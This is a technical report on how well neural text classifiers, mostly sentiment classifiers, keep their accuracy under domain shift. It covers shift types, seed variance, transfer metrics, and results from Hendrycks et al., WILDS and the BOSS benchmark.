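# Out-of-distribution robustness of neural text classifiers: what determines it and how to measure it

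## What domain shift is and how transfer is measured

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text one label from a fixed list. A sentiment classifier labels the opinion in a review as positive or negative, or rates it from one to five stars. Developers train most such classifiers on examples that are already correctly labeled. Online reviews are a convenient source because the reviewer has usually given a star rating.

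Out-of-distribution robustness is how well a classifier keeps its accuracy on text that differs in kind from its training examples. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on book reviews and then applies it, without further training, to reviews of kitchen appliances. Book reviews are the source domain and appliance reviews are the target domain. Source accuracy is the share of held-out book reviews that the classifier labels correctly, and target accuracy is the share of appliance reviews it labels correctly. The source drop is source accuracy minus target accuracy.

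### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the random seed

Developers usually build a modern classifier in two stages. They first pretrain a language model, a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, on a large body of unlabelled text, typically by having it predict hidden or following words. They then fine-tune it by continuing the training on labelled examples of one task. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, in the usual way. They added an output layer of 2,048 weights to the model's 340 million and trained the whole network for three passes through the data.

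The new layer starts with random values, and the training examples arrive in random order. Both depend on the random seed, the number that initializes the random number generator. Two training runs with the same data and settings but different seeds therefore produce different classifiers. Dodge and colleagues measured this variation by fine-tuning BERT 2,100 times on four tasks, pairing every set of initial weights with every data order. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which has 67,000 training examples from film reviews, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.28 percentage points across 225 runs. On a sentence-pair inference task with only 2,500 training examples, the standard deviation was 6.9 points, in part because some runs did no better than always guessing the more common label. Nearly all of that spread remained when only the data order or only the initial weights varied.

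The best of the 225 sentiment runs reached 95.1%, compared with 92.5% and 93.2% in two earlier publications that used the same model. The gap came from using the same data to pick the luckiest run and to report its score, but a reader could have mistaken it for an improvement in method.

Larger models have the same problem. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), accuracy varied by 7.7 points across three seeds of a 35-billion-parameter model, more than it did with any change of data or training recipe tested. The paper estimates that it would take about 11 seeds per condition to establish a difference of 6.3 points, and about 40 for a difference of 3.2. There is no safe choice of seed either. Dodge and colleagues found a few sets of initial weights that did well on all four of their tasks, but *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared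 five seeds on two standard collections of language tasks and found none that was best throughout. All of these figures describe accuracy on the kind of data used for training, so they don't show how much seeds matter on a target domain.

### What changes between two domains

"Domain" is a loose word, and people use it for topic, genre, style or medium. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, make it precise by treating a domain as a joint probability distribution p(x, y) over texts x and labels y, that is, how often each text occurs together with each label. A domain shift is then any difference between the source distribution and the target distribution. Factoring the distribution shows where a difference can enter:

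p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x)

Here p(x) is how often each text occurs, and p(y | x) is the rule that links a text to its label.

In covariate shift, only the input distribution p(x) changes. In an example from *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021), film reviewers write "movie" and reviewers of novels write "book", but both use "best" and "beautifully" as praise. A classifier trained on film reviews should transfer well to reviews of novels if it relies on the words of praise, but may not if it has learned to associate its labels with film vocabulary.

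The share of positive labels, p(y), can change too. Turney, in *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?* (2002), sampled 410 reviews from the website Epinions. Half of the film reviews recommended the film, whereas 62% of the reviews of cars, banks and holiday destinations (180 of 290) were recommendations. If only these shares change, and positive and negative reviews each read as they did before, the change is usually called label shift. It matters most for lukewarm reviews. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a review is positive equal the ratio of positive to negative reviews in the domain, multiplied by how many times as likely the review's wording is in a positive review as in a negative one. If that wording is 0.8 times as likely in a positive review, the odds are 1.3 to 1 in a domain with 62% positive reviews and 0.8 to 1 in a domain with 50%. The better prediction in the second domain is therefore negative,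 but a classifier trained in the first still predicts positive.

In concept shift, the relationship between text and label, p(y | x), changes. Turney's example is the adjective "unpredictable", which is positive when it describes a film's plot but negative when it describes a car's steering. The survey *Sentiment Analysis* (2013) adds "Go read the book", which is a recommendation in a book review but a criticism in a film review. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) gives the example "it doesn't run", which is negative for software and positive for mascara. Terminology varies between papers. The 2022 paper calls a change in p(y | x) "label shift", while *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a doctoral thesis, uses "label shift" for a change in p(y) and, like this report, calls a change in p(y | x) "concept shift".

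Whether a case is concept shift depends on how much text one looks at. The word "unpredictable" has opposite values in car and film reviews, but the phrase "unpredictable steering" has only one, because film reviewers hardly ever write it. Turney's program scored two-word phrases for this reason. A reader can nearly always tell from a whole review what the product is. When that isn't possible, a developer can add the product category to the text, so that the two uses of "it doesn't run" become different inputs with one label each.

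The same observation complicates a standard theoretical result, which bounds a classifier's error on the target by the sum of its error on the source, a distance between the two distributions of texts, and the average disagreement between the source rule and the target rule. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that the last term has no definite value when the two domains contain different texts, because no source data can determine how the film-review rule would label a sentence about steering. They instead use entropic optimal transport to pair each source text with target texts close to it, then compare the labels within the pairs, which gives a quantity that can be estimated from samples. They tested this on enzymes and two sets of images, so its usefulness for reviews has not been shown, and it would depend on a good measure of how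 close two reviews are.

Moving from one product category to another usually involves all of these changes, but researchers tend to classify it as covariate shift because they assume the task has stayed the same.

### Natural shifts, challenge sets and adversarial edits

In a natural domain shift, people wrote both collections of text for their own purposes, and the researcher only sorts them by source, product or date. A challenge set is a test written or selected to defeat a known shortcut. Such shortcuts often come from how people produced the training data. In natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, annotators who had to write a contradicting sentence often just inserted a negation. Classifiers trained on their work learned to treat "no" and "never" as signs of contradiction. For sentiment, annotators have rewritten IMDB film reviews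 to flip the label while keeping most of the words.

Adversarial edits target one classifier. An algorithm alters the text in small ways that a human reader would overlook, such as misspelling "place" as "plcae" or replacing a word with a synonym, until the classifier's label changes. Researchers report ordinary accuracy for natural shifts and challenge sets, but for most adversarial attacks they report the success rate and the number of queries an attack needs (Li, Liu and colleagues, *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, 2023).

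A result on one of these tests is weak evidence about results on another. Li and colleagues cite training methods that improve performance on one kind of shifted data and reduce it on another. Calderon and colleagues measured more than 14,000 natural domain shifts and concluded that challenge sets are useful for diagnosis but overstate how badly classifiers transfer. This overstatement is expected because the examples in challenge sets are chosen for their difficulty.

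### Detecting unfamiliar text

Out-of-distribution robustness differs from out-of-distribution detection, the task of flagging texts unlike the training data. How well a model detects such texts is little guide to how accurately a classifier labels them. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* used one language model, GPT-2, to score how surprising each text was and another, RoBERTa, to classify its sentiment. Both had been fine-tuned on the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which consists of sentences from film reviews. When a random one of these sentences was paired with a random Yelp review of a business, GPT-2 scored the Yelp review as more surprising 98.7% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Yet RoBERTa was slightly more accurate on Yelp (94.4%) than on the film reviews (93.8%).

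When both models were trained on Yelp instead, detection was about as good, at 98.9%, but accuracy fell from 98.2% on Yelp to 88.9% on the film reviews. The distance between two domains is the same in both directions, so distance cannot fully explain a source drop. The thesis on distributional shift describes a common measure of that distance, the proxy A-distance. It equals 2(1 − 2e), where e is the lowest error rate that a given family of classifiers can reach in telling the two domains apart. It ranges from 0, when the classifiers cannot separate the domains at all, to 2, when they can separate them perfectly. According to comparisons cited in the thesis, it is competitive with other measures at predicting how much accuracy falls.

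RoBERTa's confidence was a poor detector of Yelp reviews, at 57.5%. A well-calibrated classifier, one whose confidence matches how often it is right, should stay confident on unfamiliar text that it labels correctly, so poor detection is not a defect in such a classifier.

### Three questions about transfer

Someone planning to use a classifier on a new domain may want to know how accurate it will be there, how far its accuracy will fall, or which of several classifiers will do best. Testing on labelled text from the target domain answers all three questions. Labels are expensive, however, so much research tries to predict the answers from unlabelled target text or from properties of the classifier alone. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) treats testing, prediction and the study of classifier properties as separate tasks.

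People often confuse the three questions, partly because a developer who knows a classifier's source accuracy can subtract the forecast target accuracy from it to forecast the drop. Comparisons between classifiers can't be converted this way. In an invented example, four classifiers trained on book reviews label appliance reviews, and a simple forecasting rule predicts that each will lose 5 points of accuracy.

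| Classifier | Source accuracy (%) | Target accuracy (%) | Source drop (points) | Predicted target accuracy (%) | Absolute error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94 | 85 | 9 | 89 | 4 |
| B | 92 | 87 | 5 | 87 | 0 |
| C | 90 | 84 | 6 | 85 | 1 |
| D | 82 | 80 | 2 | 77 | 3 |
| Mean | 89.5 | 84.0 | 5.5 | 84.5 | 2.0 |
| Standard deviation | 5.3 | 2.9 | 2.9 | | |

The standard deviation measures how widely the classifiers' values spread around their mean. For the source drop, the differences from the mean of 5.5 are 3.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −3.5, and their squares add up to 25. Dividing by 3, one fewer than the number of classifiers, and taking the square root gives 2.9 points.

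Classifier D has the smallest drop, but only because its source accuracy was already low. It also has the lowest target accuracy, and B is the best choice for labeling appliance reviews correctly. (The target drop is a different measure, which compares a classifier with one trained on the target domain.) Source accuracy can also mislead, since A is more accurate than B on books but less accurate on appliances. *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) gives a more extreme example from a simulation, in which a classifier that used a feature tied to the label only in the source data made errors on 14% of source examples and 75% of target examples. A classifier without that feature had lower source accuracy but did better on the target.

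Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings match. It is the number of pairs of classifiers that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four classifiers make six pairs. Rankings by source and target accuracy put five of these in the same order and differ only on A and B, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Ranking by smallest drop matches the target ranking on two pairs and reverses four, so tau is (2 − 4)/6, or −0.33. In this example, picking the classifier with the smallest drop is worse than picking at random.

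Mean absolute error measures how close the forecasts are to the true figures. The 5-point rule's errors are 4, 0, 1 and 3 points, which average 2.0. If the rule subtracted 15 points instead, the mean absolute error would rise to 9.5, but tau would stay at 0.67 because the order of the forecasts would not change. A forecast can therefore be useless for predicting a classifier's accuracy and still help in choosing a classifier.

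R-squared compares the forecasts with a baseline that predicts the average target accuracy, 84%, for every classifier. It is 1 minus the forecasts' sum of squared errors divided by the baseline's. A value of 1 means perfect forecasts, and a negative value means forecasts worse than the baseline. Here both sums are 26, so R-squared is 0, even though the 5-point rule orders five of the six pairs correctly and the baseline orders none. R-squared can also refer to the squared correlation, which measures how well the best straight line through the points fits. The squared correlation between source and target accuracy in the table is 0.82. To interpret a published R-squared, a reader therefore needs to know which of the two it is and whether the forecaster fitted the line on the same classifiers.

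Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, used all three measures on classifiers each trained on one of ten categories of Amazon reviews. To forecast accuracy for one pair of training and test categories, they fitted a straight line to classifiers trained on the other eight categories and tested on that test category. They scored the forecasts by R-squared and mean absolute error. Fitting the line requires labelled reviews from the test category, but ranking classifiers by the raw predictor does not. They scored those rankings by Kendall's tau, once among classifiers with the same training category and once with the training categories mixed.

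## Testing on unseen product categories and reviewers

Amazon reviews have long been a common source of test data for transfer between domains. Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007), in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*, used reviews from four product categories: books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. Training a sentiment classifier on one category and testing it on each of the others gives twelve pairs of source and target domain. Labelling reviews for every domain is impractical, so Blitzer and colleagues mainly wanted to improve domain adaptation, in which a developer also trains on unlabelled text from the target domain. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, observe that researchers now use such early datasets less, partly because they are much smaller than modern ones.

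### Film and restaurant reviews

In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared thirteen models without adapting any of them to the target. The simplest was a bag-of-words classifier, which counts the words in a text and ignores their order. Several others started from word2vec or GloVe, two published collections that represent each word as a list of numbers. Each of these classifiers averaged the lists for the words in a review, read the words in order with an LSTM network, or scanned short runs of neighbouring words with a convolutional network. The remaining models were pretrained Transformers, including BERT Base and Large, RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT.

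Hendrycks and colleagues trained each classifier on one of two sets of film reviews and tested it on both. SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, contains short extracts from professional critics, while IMDb contains full-length reviews by ordinary viewers. The drops in accuracy below are the published figures, and some differ by 0.1 from those calculated from the rounded accuracies.

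| Classifier | Trained on SST-2: accuracy on SST-2 (%) | Accuracy on IMDb (%) | Source drop | Trained on IMDb: accuracy on IMDb (%) | Accuracy on SST-2 (%) | Source drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 80.6 | 73.9 | 6.8 | 85.9 | 78.3 | 7.6 |
| Average, word2vec | 81.4 | 76.4 | 5.0 | 84.8 | 68.5 | 16.3 |
| LSTM, word2vec | 87.5 | 78.0 | 9.5 | 89.9 | 63.7 | 26.3 |
| Convolutional, word2vec | 85.3 | 81.0 | 4.4 | 91.0 | 83.0 | 8.0 |
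| Average, GloVe | 80.3 | 74.5 | 5.8 | 83.5 | 77.5 | 6.1 |
| LSTM, GloVe | 87.4 | 82.1 | 5.3 | 91.3 | 79.9 | 11.4 |
| Convolutional, GloVe | 84.8 | 81.0 | 3.8 | 91.0 | 80.0 | 10.9 |
| BERT Base | 91.9 | 87.5 | 4.4 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 4.3 |
| BERT Large | 93.6 | 88.3 | 5.3 | 92.9 | 88.6 | 4.3 |
| RoBERTa | 95.6 | 92.8 | 2.8 | 94.3 | 91.0 | 3.4 |

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded from their experiments that pretrained Transformers transfer better than earlier models, larger ones do not reliably transfer better than smaller ones, distillation can harm transfer, and more varied pretraining data can improve it.

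The film reviews support the first conclusion if the measure is target accuracy. In both directions, every Transformer in the table beat every other classifier on the target. The most informative comparison is between classifiers with similar source accuracy. On IMDb, the LSTM with GloVe scored 91.3% and BERT Base 91.8%, so a developer who tested only on IMDb would have had little reason to prefer BERT. On SST-2, the LSTM scored 79.9% and BERT 87.6%.

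The source drop ranks the classifiers less consistently. Among those trained on IMDb, the Transformers lost the least. Among those trained on SST-2, the convolutional network with GloVe lost 3.8 points, less than either size of BERT, but its target accuracy was at least 6.5 points lower than theirs.

The results also don't show why Transformers transfer better. Word2vec and GloVe are also pretrained, and the amount of text can't be the whole explanation. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that GloVe was trained on roughly 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and BERT on about 3 billion. None of the thirteen models was a Transformer without pretraining, so the effect of the network's design can't be separated from that of the pretraining method. The test was also mild, since both datasets contain film reviews, and the developers of the later BOSS benchmark objected that the two are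 too alike.

Differences were much smaller on Yelp restaurant reviews. Hendrycks and colleagues sorted the reviews by cuisine (American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese), trained on each cuisine and tested on the other three. The figures below are averages over the twelve published train-test pairs for eight of the classifiers.

| Classifier | Mean target accuracy (%) | Mean source drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
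| Bag of words | 82.9 | 2.5 |
| Average, GloVe | 82.0 | 3.9 |
| LSTM, word2vec | 87.8 | 0.8 |
| Convolutional, GloVe | 89.4 | 0.7 |
| DistilBERT | 91.6 | −0.6 |
| BERT Base | 90.5 | 0.8 |
| BERT Large | 90.9 | 0.9 |
| RoBERTa | 92.2 | 0.9 |

The Transformers again had the highest target accuracy, but most of them lost about as much accuracy when tested on a different cuisine as the LSTM and the convolutional network did. They scored higher because they classify restaurant reviews better in general, including reviews of the cuisine they were trained on. Small differences in this table are weak evidence. Nearly all the published Yelp accuracies are multiples of 0.2, as they would be with 500 test reviews per cuisine. If so, the standard error of a single accuracy near 91% is about 1.3 points, not counting variation between training runs.

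Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned BERT Base to predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews, from one to five. They took 50,000 reviews from each of seven categories, five of clothing and footwear and two of entertainment, and trained on one category at a time. Accuracy changed little between closely related categories such as men's, women's and baby clothing, but fell sharply between distant ones, for example from baby clothing to music. In the main text, they describe Transformers' accuracy on Amazon as fluctuating only slightly. This fits the clothing categories, which make up most of the test, better than it fits a move from clothing to entertainment.

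### Model size, distillation and pretraining data

Hendrycks and colleagues based their conclusion about size on the source drop. They plotted the fall in accuracy from SST-2 to IMDb for two sizes of BERT and four of ALBERT, and found that larger models did not lose less. In the film-review table, BERT Large lost 5.3 points and BERT Base lost 4.4. But BERT Large was still 0.8 points more accurate on IMDb, and 1.0 point more accurate on SST-2 when trained on IMDb, so a developer choosing between the two for accuracy on the target would pick it in both cases. These margins are small enough that another training run might reverse them, and the published tables give no spread across runs.

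Distillation trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT, runs faster and takes less memory. The evidence that distillation harms transfer comes mainly from ReCoRD, a reading comprehension test that uses CNN and Daily Mail articles. After training on CNN articles, DistilBERT answered 45.0% of CNN questions correctly but 34.8% of Daily Mail questions, a drop of 10.2 points, compared with 6.6 points for BERT Base.

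When trained on the Daily Mail instead of CNN, DistilBERT scored 7.2 points higher on CNN than on the Daily Mail, and BERT Base scored 3.6 points higher. The Daily Mail questions are evidently harder for both models, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. The target drop removes this difference in difficulty by comparing two classifiers on the same questions. On the Daily Mail, DistilBERT scored 36.7% when trained there and 34.8% when trained on CNN, a target drop of 1.9 points. BERT Base had a target drop of 1.5 points, only 0.4 points smaller, so most of the apparent harm from distillation disappears on this measure.

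Other tasks give mixed evidence. In natural language inference, when both models were trained on telephone conversations and tested on letters, DistilBERT lost 1.9 points and BERT Base gained 0.9. On Yelp, however, DistilBERT matched or beat BERT Base in 11 of the 12 transfers between cuisines. The film-review results don't include DistilBERT. These results are a good reason to test a distilled classifier on the target data before using it, but they don't establish that distillation usually makes sentiment classifiers transfer worse.

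The evidence that pretraining data matters is that RoBERTa transferred better than BERT Large. When trained on SST-2, RoBERTa was 4.5 points more accurate on IMDb, and its source drop was about half as large. Hendrycks and colleagues say only that the amount of pretraining data is one of the largest differences between the two models. RoBERTa's developers also trained it for longer and in larger batches, and they dropped one of BERT's two pretraining tasks. Any of these changes could have contributed to the better transfer. Even if the data were wholly responsible, the comparison couldn't show whether the cause was more text or more varied text, because RoBERTa's data differed in both respects. Separating these effects would require pretraining several models that differ only in their data.

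### Twenty-three product categories

WILDS collects ten datasets, from tissue slides to computer code, with natural domain shifts. While choosing its Amazon test, Koh and colleagues ran a larger version of the category experiment. They fine-tuned BERT Base to predict star ratings, using up to a million reviews of books, films and television, home and kitchen goods, and electronics, and tested it on 23 other categories.

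The classifier was 75.4% accurate on new reviews from the four training categories. Its accuracy on the 23 unseen categories ranged from 69.4% for luxury beauty products to 91.2% for gift cards. The source drop was negative for 18 of them, meaning the classifier was more accurate on those categories than on the ones it was trained on, probably because star ratings are easier to predict in some categories than in others.

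Koh and colleagues therefore also trained classifiers on the target categories. For clothing, shoes and jewellery, the classifier trained on that category reached 83.0% accuracy, compared with 75.2% for the one trained on the four other categories. The target drop is 7.8 points but the source drop is only 0.2, so the usual comparison with source accuracy would have missed nearly all of the loss. For pet supplies the target drop was 2.0 points, and most other categories showed smaller gaps or none. Some of those comparisons probably understate the loss, because small categories had far fewer than a million reviews to train on.

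The experiment also gives evidence on whether varied data helps, although the data are labelled reviews rather than pretraining text. Koh and colleagues trained a second classifier on the same number of reviews, all of books. The classifier trained on four categories was more accurate on 20 of the 23 unseen categories, by 1.5 points on average over all 23. Its largest gain was 4.2 points, on patio, lawn and garden products. It had no advantage on Kindle Store reviews, which is unsurprising because they resemble book reviews. Because the two training sets differed in variety but not in size, this is better evidence for the benefit of variety than the comparison of BERT with RoBERTa.

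### Unseen reviewers

Amazon-WILDS, the Amazon dataset Koh and colleagues included in the benchmark, tests classifiers on new reviewers instead of new products. The training set has 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people. The test set has 100,050 reviews, 75 from each of 1,334 other people. The classifier again predicts one to five stars, and an error of one star counts the same as an error of four.

The main score is accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. A researcher measures the classifier's accuracy separately for each reviewer, ranks the reviewers by accuracy and takes the figure for the reviewer who ranks above a tenth of the others. The score is meant to identify classifiers that work well for most reviewers but badly for some.

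Koh and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT in the standard way, which minimizes the average error over all training reviews, and with four methods intended to make performance more even:

- CORAL adds a penalty when the network's internal representations of reviews have different means and covariances for different reviewers.
- IRM (invariant risk minimization) adds a penalty when the best final layer for one reviewer differs from the best final layer for another.
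- Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) concentrates training on the reviewers for whom the classifier currently does worst.
- Reweighting gives rare star ratings more influence, so that each of the five ratings counts equally.

| Training method | Average, reviewers seen in training (%) | 10th percentile, seen (%) | Average, unseen reviewers (%) | 10th percentile, unseen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
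| Standard | 74.7 | 57.3 | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| CORAL | 73.4 | 55.1 | 71.1 | 52.9 |
| IRM | 72.9 | 54.7 | 70.5 | 52.4 |
| Group DRO | 72.5 | 55.8 | 70.0 | 53.3 |
| Reweighting | 70.7 | 54.4 | 68.6 | 52.0 |

Standard training had the highest score in every column, but some of the differences are tiny. With 75 reviews per person, one review changes a person's accuracy by 1.3 points, so the 0.5-point gap between standard training and group DRO at the 10th percentile is less than one review. None of the four methods helped on this dataset, but the table doesn't show that they did serious harm at the 10th percentile. Group DRO did help on another WILDS dataset, which contains online comments labelled as toxic or not. There it raised accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%.

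Average accuracy was 71.9%, but accuracy for individual reviewers ranged from 100% down to 12%, or 9 correct ratings out of 75. For one reviewer in ten, the classifier got nearly half or more of the ratings wrong. This variation matters a good deal if a company uses the predictions to decide which dissatisfied customers to contact, but little if it wants only the average rating of a product and the errors cancel out.

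Some spread would occur even if every reviewer were equally easy to classify, because 75 reviews are a small sample. If the classifier had a 71.9% chance of being right on each review, a reviewer's accuracy would have a standard deviation of

√(0.719 × 0.281 / 75) = 0.052,

or 5.2 points. The 10th percentile of a normal distribution lies 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, which here gives about 65%. Koh and colleagues calculated 65.4% with the exact binomial distribution. The observed 53.8% is far lower, so most of the spread reflects real differences between reviewers.

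Unfamiliarity accounts for only a small part of these differences. Moving from seen to unseen reviewers lowered the average by 2.8 points and the 10th percentile by 3.5. Even among reviewers whose other reviews were in the training data, the 10th percentile was 17.4 points below the average. Amazon-WILDS therefore mainly tests how evenly a classifier performs across reviewers, and secondarily how well it transfers to new ones.

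The reason for such low accuracy on some reviewers is less clear. Their text may contain little information about the rating they gave, in which case no classifier could do much better. Koh and colleagues couldn't check this by training on these reviewers alone, because each had written too few reviews. Reviewers may also use the stars differently. If one gives five stars to a product that "works fine" and another gives it three, that is concept shift. A classifier given only the text must then be wrong about at least one of them. CORAL and IRM push the network towards features and rules that suit all reviewers, so they can't solve this.

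*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) provides evidence for the second explanation. It gave the classifier each review to be rated along with 20 other reviews by the same person, without their star ratings. The classifier used a language model that accepts longer texts than BERT does. Average and 10th-percentile accuracy on Amazon-WILDS both rose compared with ordinary training on the pooled reviews. A person's writing evidently contains some information about how they award stars. The method needs several reviews from each new person, so it can't help with someone's first review.

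The size of the reviewer effect depends on the website. Koh and colleagues ran a similar test on Yelp with BERT Base and 25 reviews per person. Average accuracy for unseen reviewers was 71.5% and the 10th percentile was 56.0%, only about 4 points below the 60.1% expected from chance variation. The 10th percentile was the same for seen and unseen reviewers. Koh and colleagues left Yelp out of WILDS because they wanted datasets on which a domain shift causes a substantial loss. They also left out a test on Amazon reviews from later years, where training on reviews from the test period improved accuracy by at most 1.1 points. Because of this selection, the losses in WILDS are larger than a developer should expect from an arbitrary change of reviewer, product or date.

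### Later tests of size and pretraining data

In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2023) returned to the questions about model size and pretraining data. They asked whether models that need fewer labelled examples to reach a given source accuracy also transfer better. They used 14 datasets for sentiment, natural language inference and question answering. The sentiment datasets were SST-2, IMDb and Amazon reviews of films and television.

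Liu and colleagues compared classifiers at equal source accuracy and called the one with the higher target accuracy more robust. This avoids the conflict between target accuracy and source drop, because the classifier with the higher target accuracy then always has the smaller drop as well. Two models rarely have exactly the same source accuracy, so the team trained each model on samples of different sizes, plotted its target accuracy against its source accuracy, and interpolated between the points.

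Liu and colleagues used five versions of BERT, from Tiny with 2 layers to Large with 24, to study the effect of model size. Larger versions needed fewer labelled examples on all three tasks. Among sentiment classifiers trained on IMDb, larger versions also transferred better on average than smaller ones with the same IMDb accuracy. BERT Large transferred better than BERT Base only above about 92% accuracy on IMDb. Liu and colleagues suspect that training BERT Large on fewer than 1,000 examples was unstable. In natural language inference and question answering, size made little difference to transfer.

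The one clear exception within sentiment was training on SST-2 and testing on IMDb, where larger versions improved on SST-2 without a matching improvement on IMDb. Liu and colleagues attribute this to length, because SST-2 consists of single sentences and IMDb of whole paragraphs, and a larger model is no better at handling texts longer than those it was fine-tuned on. This is plausible, but a direct test would have to vary the length of the reviews and keep everything else the same.

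The exception matters because Hendrycks and colleagues used the same pair, SST-2 to IMDb, for their plot of model size. Their finding holds for that pair but was a poor basis for generalizing about sentiment classifiers. Later evidence suggests that a larger BERT usually helps a sentiment classifier transfer, but a developer who trains on short texts and applies the classifier to long ones should not count on that benefit.

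To test the effect of pretraining data, Liu and colleagues compared versions of RoBERTa Base pretrained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens of web text. Unlike BERT and RoBERTa, these versions differ in little besides the amount of data. More pretraining text improved average transfer in sentiment and natural language inference, but not in question answering. This supports part of the earlier conclusion, but all three versions learned from the same kind of text, so the experiment did not test the effect of variety. The largest amount was also only a third of what BERT's developers used, so the result may not extend to the gap between BERT and RoBERTa.

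Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to fill in a missing word in a sentence about the review, instead of using a new output layer. This improved average transfer when labelled examples were scarce, but for sentiment the advantage had essentially disappeared by about 130 examples.

### Frozen features and full fine-tuning

If pretraining provides most of what transfers, fine-tuning the whole network might be unnecessary or even harmful. A developer can instead freeze the pretrained weights and train only a simple classifier, called a probe, on the network's internal representation of each text. Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, compared the two approaches for classifying texts as human-written or AI-written. The target domain was text from AI generators that were absent from the training data.

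Smirnov measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Trained on the same data, the probe scored 0.752 on new generators and the fully fine-tuned detector scored 0.831. Fine-tuning scored higher on four of the five network architectures tested. The probe still achieved 76% of the fine-tuned detector's advantage over guessing (0.252 / 0.331), so most of the ability to recognize text from new generators was available before fine-tuning.

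In the paper, a probe trained on about 25 labelled texts per class from the target domain scored 0.893, higher than the detector fine-tuned on about 30,000 texts, which had seen no labelled texts from that domain. With 50 labelled texts per class, the probe scored 0.929. The comparison shows how valuable a few target labels can be. It doesn't show that frozen features transfer better than fine-tuned ones, and Smirnov states that they do not. A fairer test of the two approaches would also give the fine-tuned detector the same 25 texts per class.

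Smirnov also split the fine-tuned detector's internal signal into a part already present after pretraining and a part added by fine-tuning. On new generators, the pretrained part scored between about 0.72 and 0.86, and the added part between 0.55 and 0.60. The pretrained part mostly measures how predictable a text is to a language model. AI text tends to be predictable, and predictability is closely tied to what language models learn in pretraining, so AI-text detection may suit frozen features unusually well. Sentiment has no such direct connection to predictability. Even for AI text, the pretrained signal did not beat the fine-tuned detector in any of 27 comparisons on output from commercial generators of 2025.

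## The BOSS benchmark and its harder sentiment tests

A pretrained classifier loses only a few points of accuracy when moved between film-review datasets or between restaurant cuisines, so such tests can hardly show whether a new training method helps. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, made this objection to earlier work and built a harder benchmark, BOSS. It covers sentiment, toxic comments, natural language inference, named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organizations in a text) and extractive question answering (picking out the words in a passage that answer a question). Each task has one source dataset and three targets. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes BOSS as a notable effort to make such tests harder.

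### Choosing the source and the targets

Yuan and colleagues first looked for a source dataset large and varied enough to teach a classifier the task. For sentiment they chose Amazon reviews, which come in 29 product categories. They cut the large categories to 20,000 reviews each so they wouldn't dominate the dataset. They kept only reviews with one, three or five stars, labeled them negative, neutral and positive, and sampled 10,000 training reviews for each label.

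Yuan's team next looked for targets that differ from the source and from each other. They used SimCSE, a neural network that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They averaged the embeddings in each dataset and multiplied the cosine similarity between the averages by 100, so identical averages score 100 and unrelated ones about 0. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and IMDb, which both contain film reviews, scored 84.62, so including both would have added little variety.

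Finally, the team trained a classifier on the source and kept the targets on which its accuracy fell furthest. This favoured SST over IMDb.

| Dataset | Texts | Labels | Accuracy of the Amazon classifier (%) | Source drop (points) | Role in BOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Product reviews | 3 | 90.94 | | Source |
| IMDb | Film reviews by viewers | 2 | 92.69 | −1.75 | Rejected |
| Yelp | Reviews of businesses | 3 | 89.25 | 1.69 | Rejected |
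| SST | Sentences from film reviews | 3 | 75.16 | 15.78 | Target |
| SemEval | Tweets | 3 | 49.90 | 41.04 | Target |
| DynaSent | Sentences meant to be hard for classifiers | 3 | 47.38 | 43.56 | Target |

The IMDb figure is not comparable with the others because IMDb has no neutral reviews. Random guessing between its two labels would score 50%, compared with 33% on a balanced dataset with three labels. The negative drop therefore doesn't show that the classifier handles film reviews better than product reviews.

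It is also unclear which classifier produced these figures. Captions in the paper attribute the selection results to T5-large, a pretrained model with about 740 million weights, but the comparison of training methods gives the same figures, to two decimal places, for the smaller T5-base. One script in *ood nlp*, the code that accompanies the paper, produces both sets of results, so they probably come from the same training run. T5-base is the more likely model because the paper's description of the selection for question answering also names it.

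### Why accuracy fell so far

As with WILDS, the selection of tests overstates the loss a developer should typically expect. The mean source drop is 33.5 points over the three chosen targets, but 20.1 if IMDb and Yelp are added back. BOSS is still useful for comparing training methods because it leaves plenty of room for improvement.

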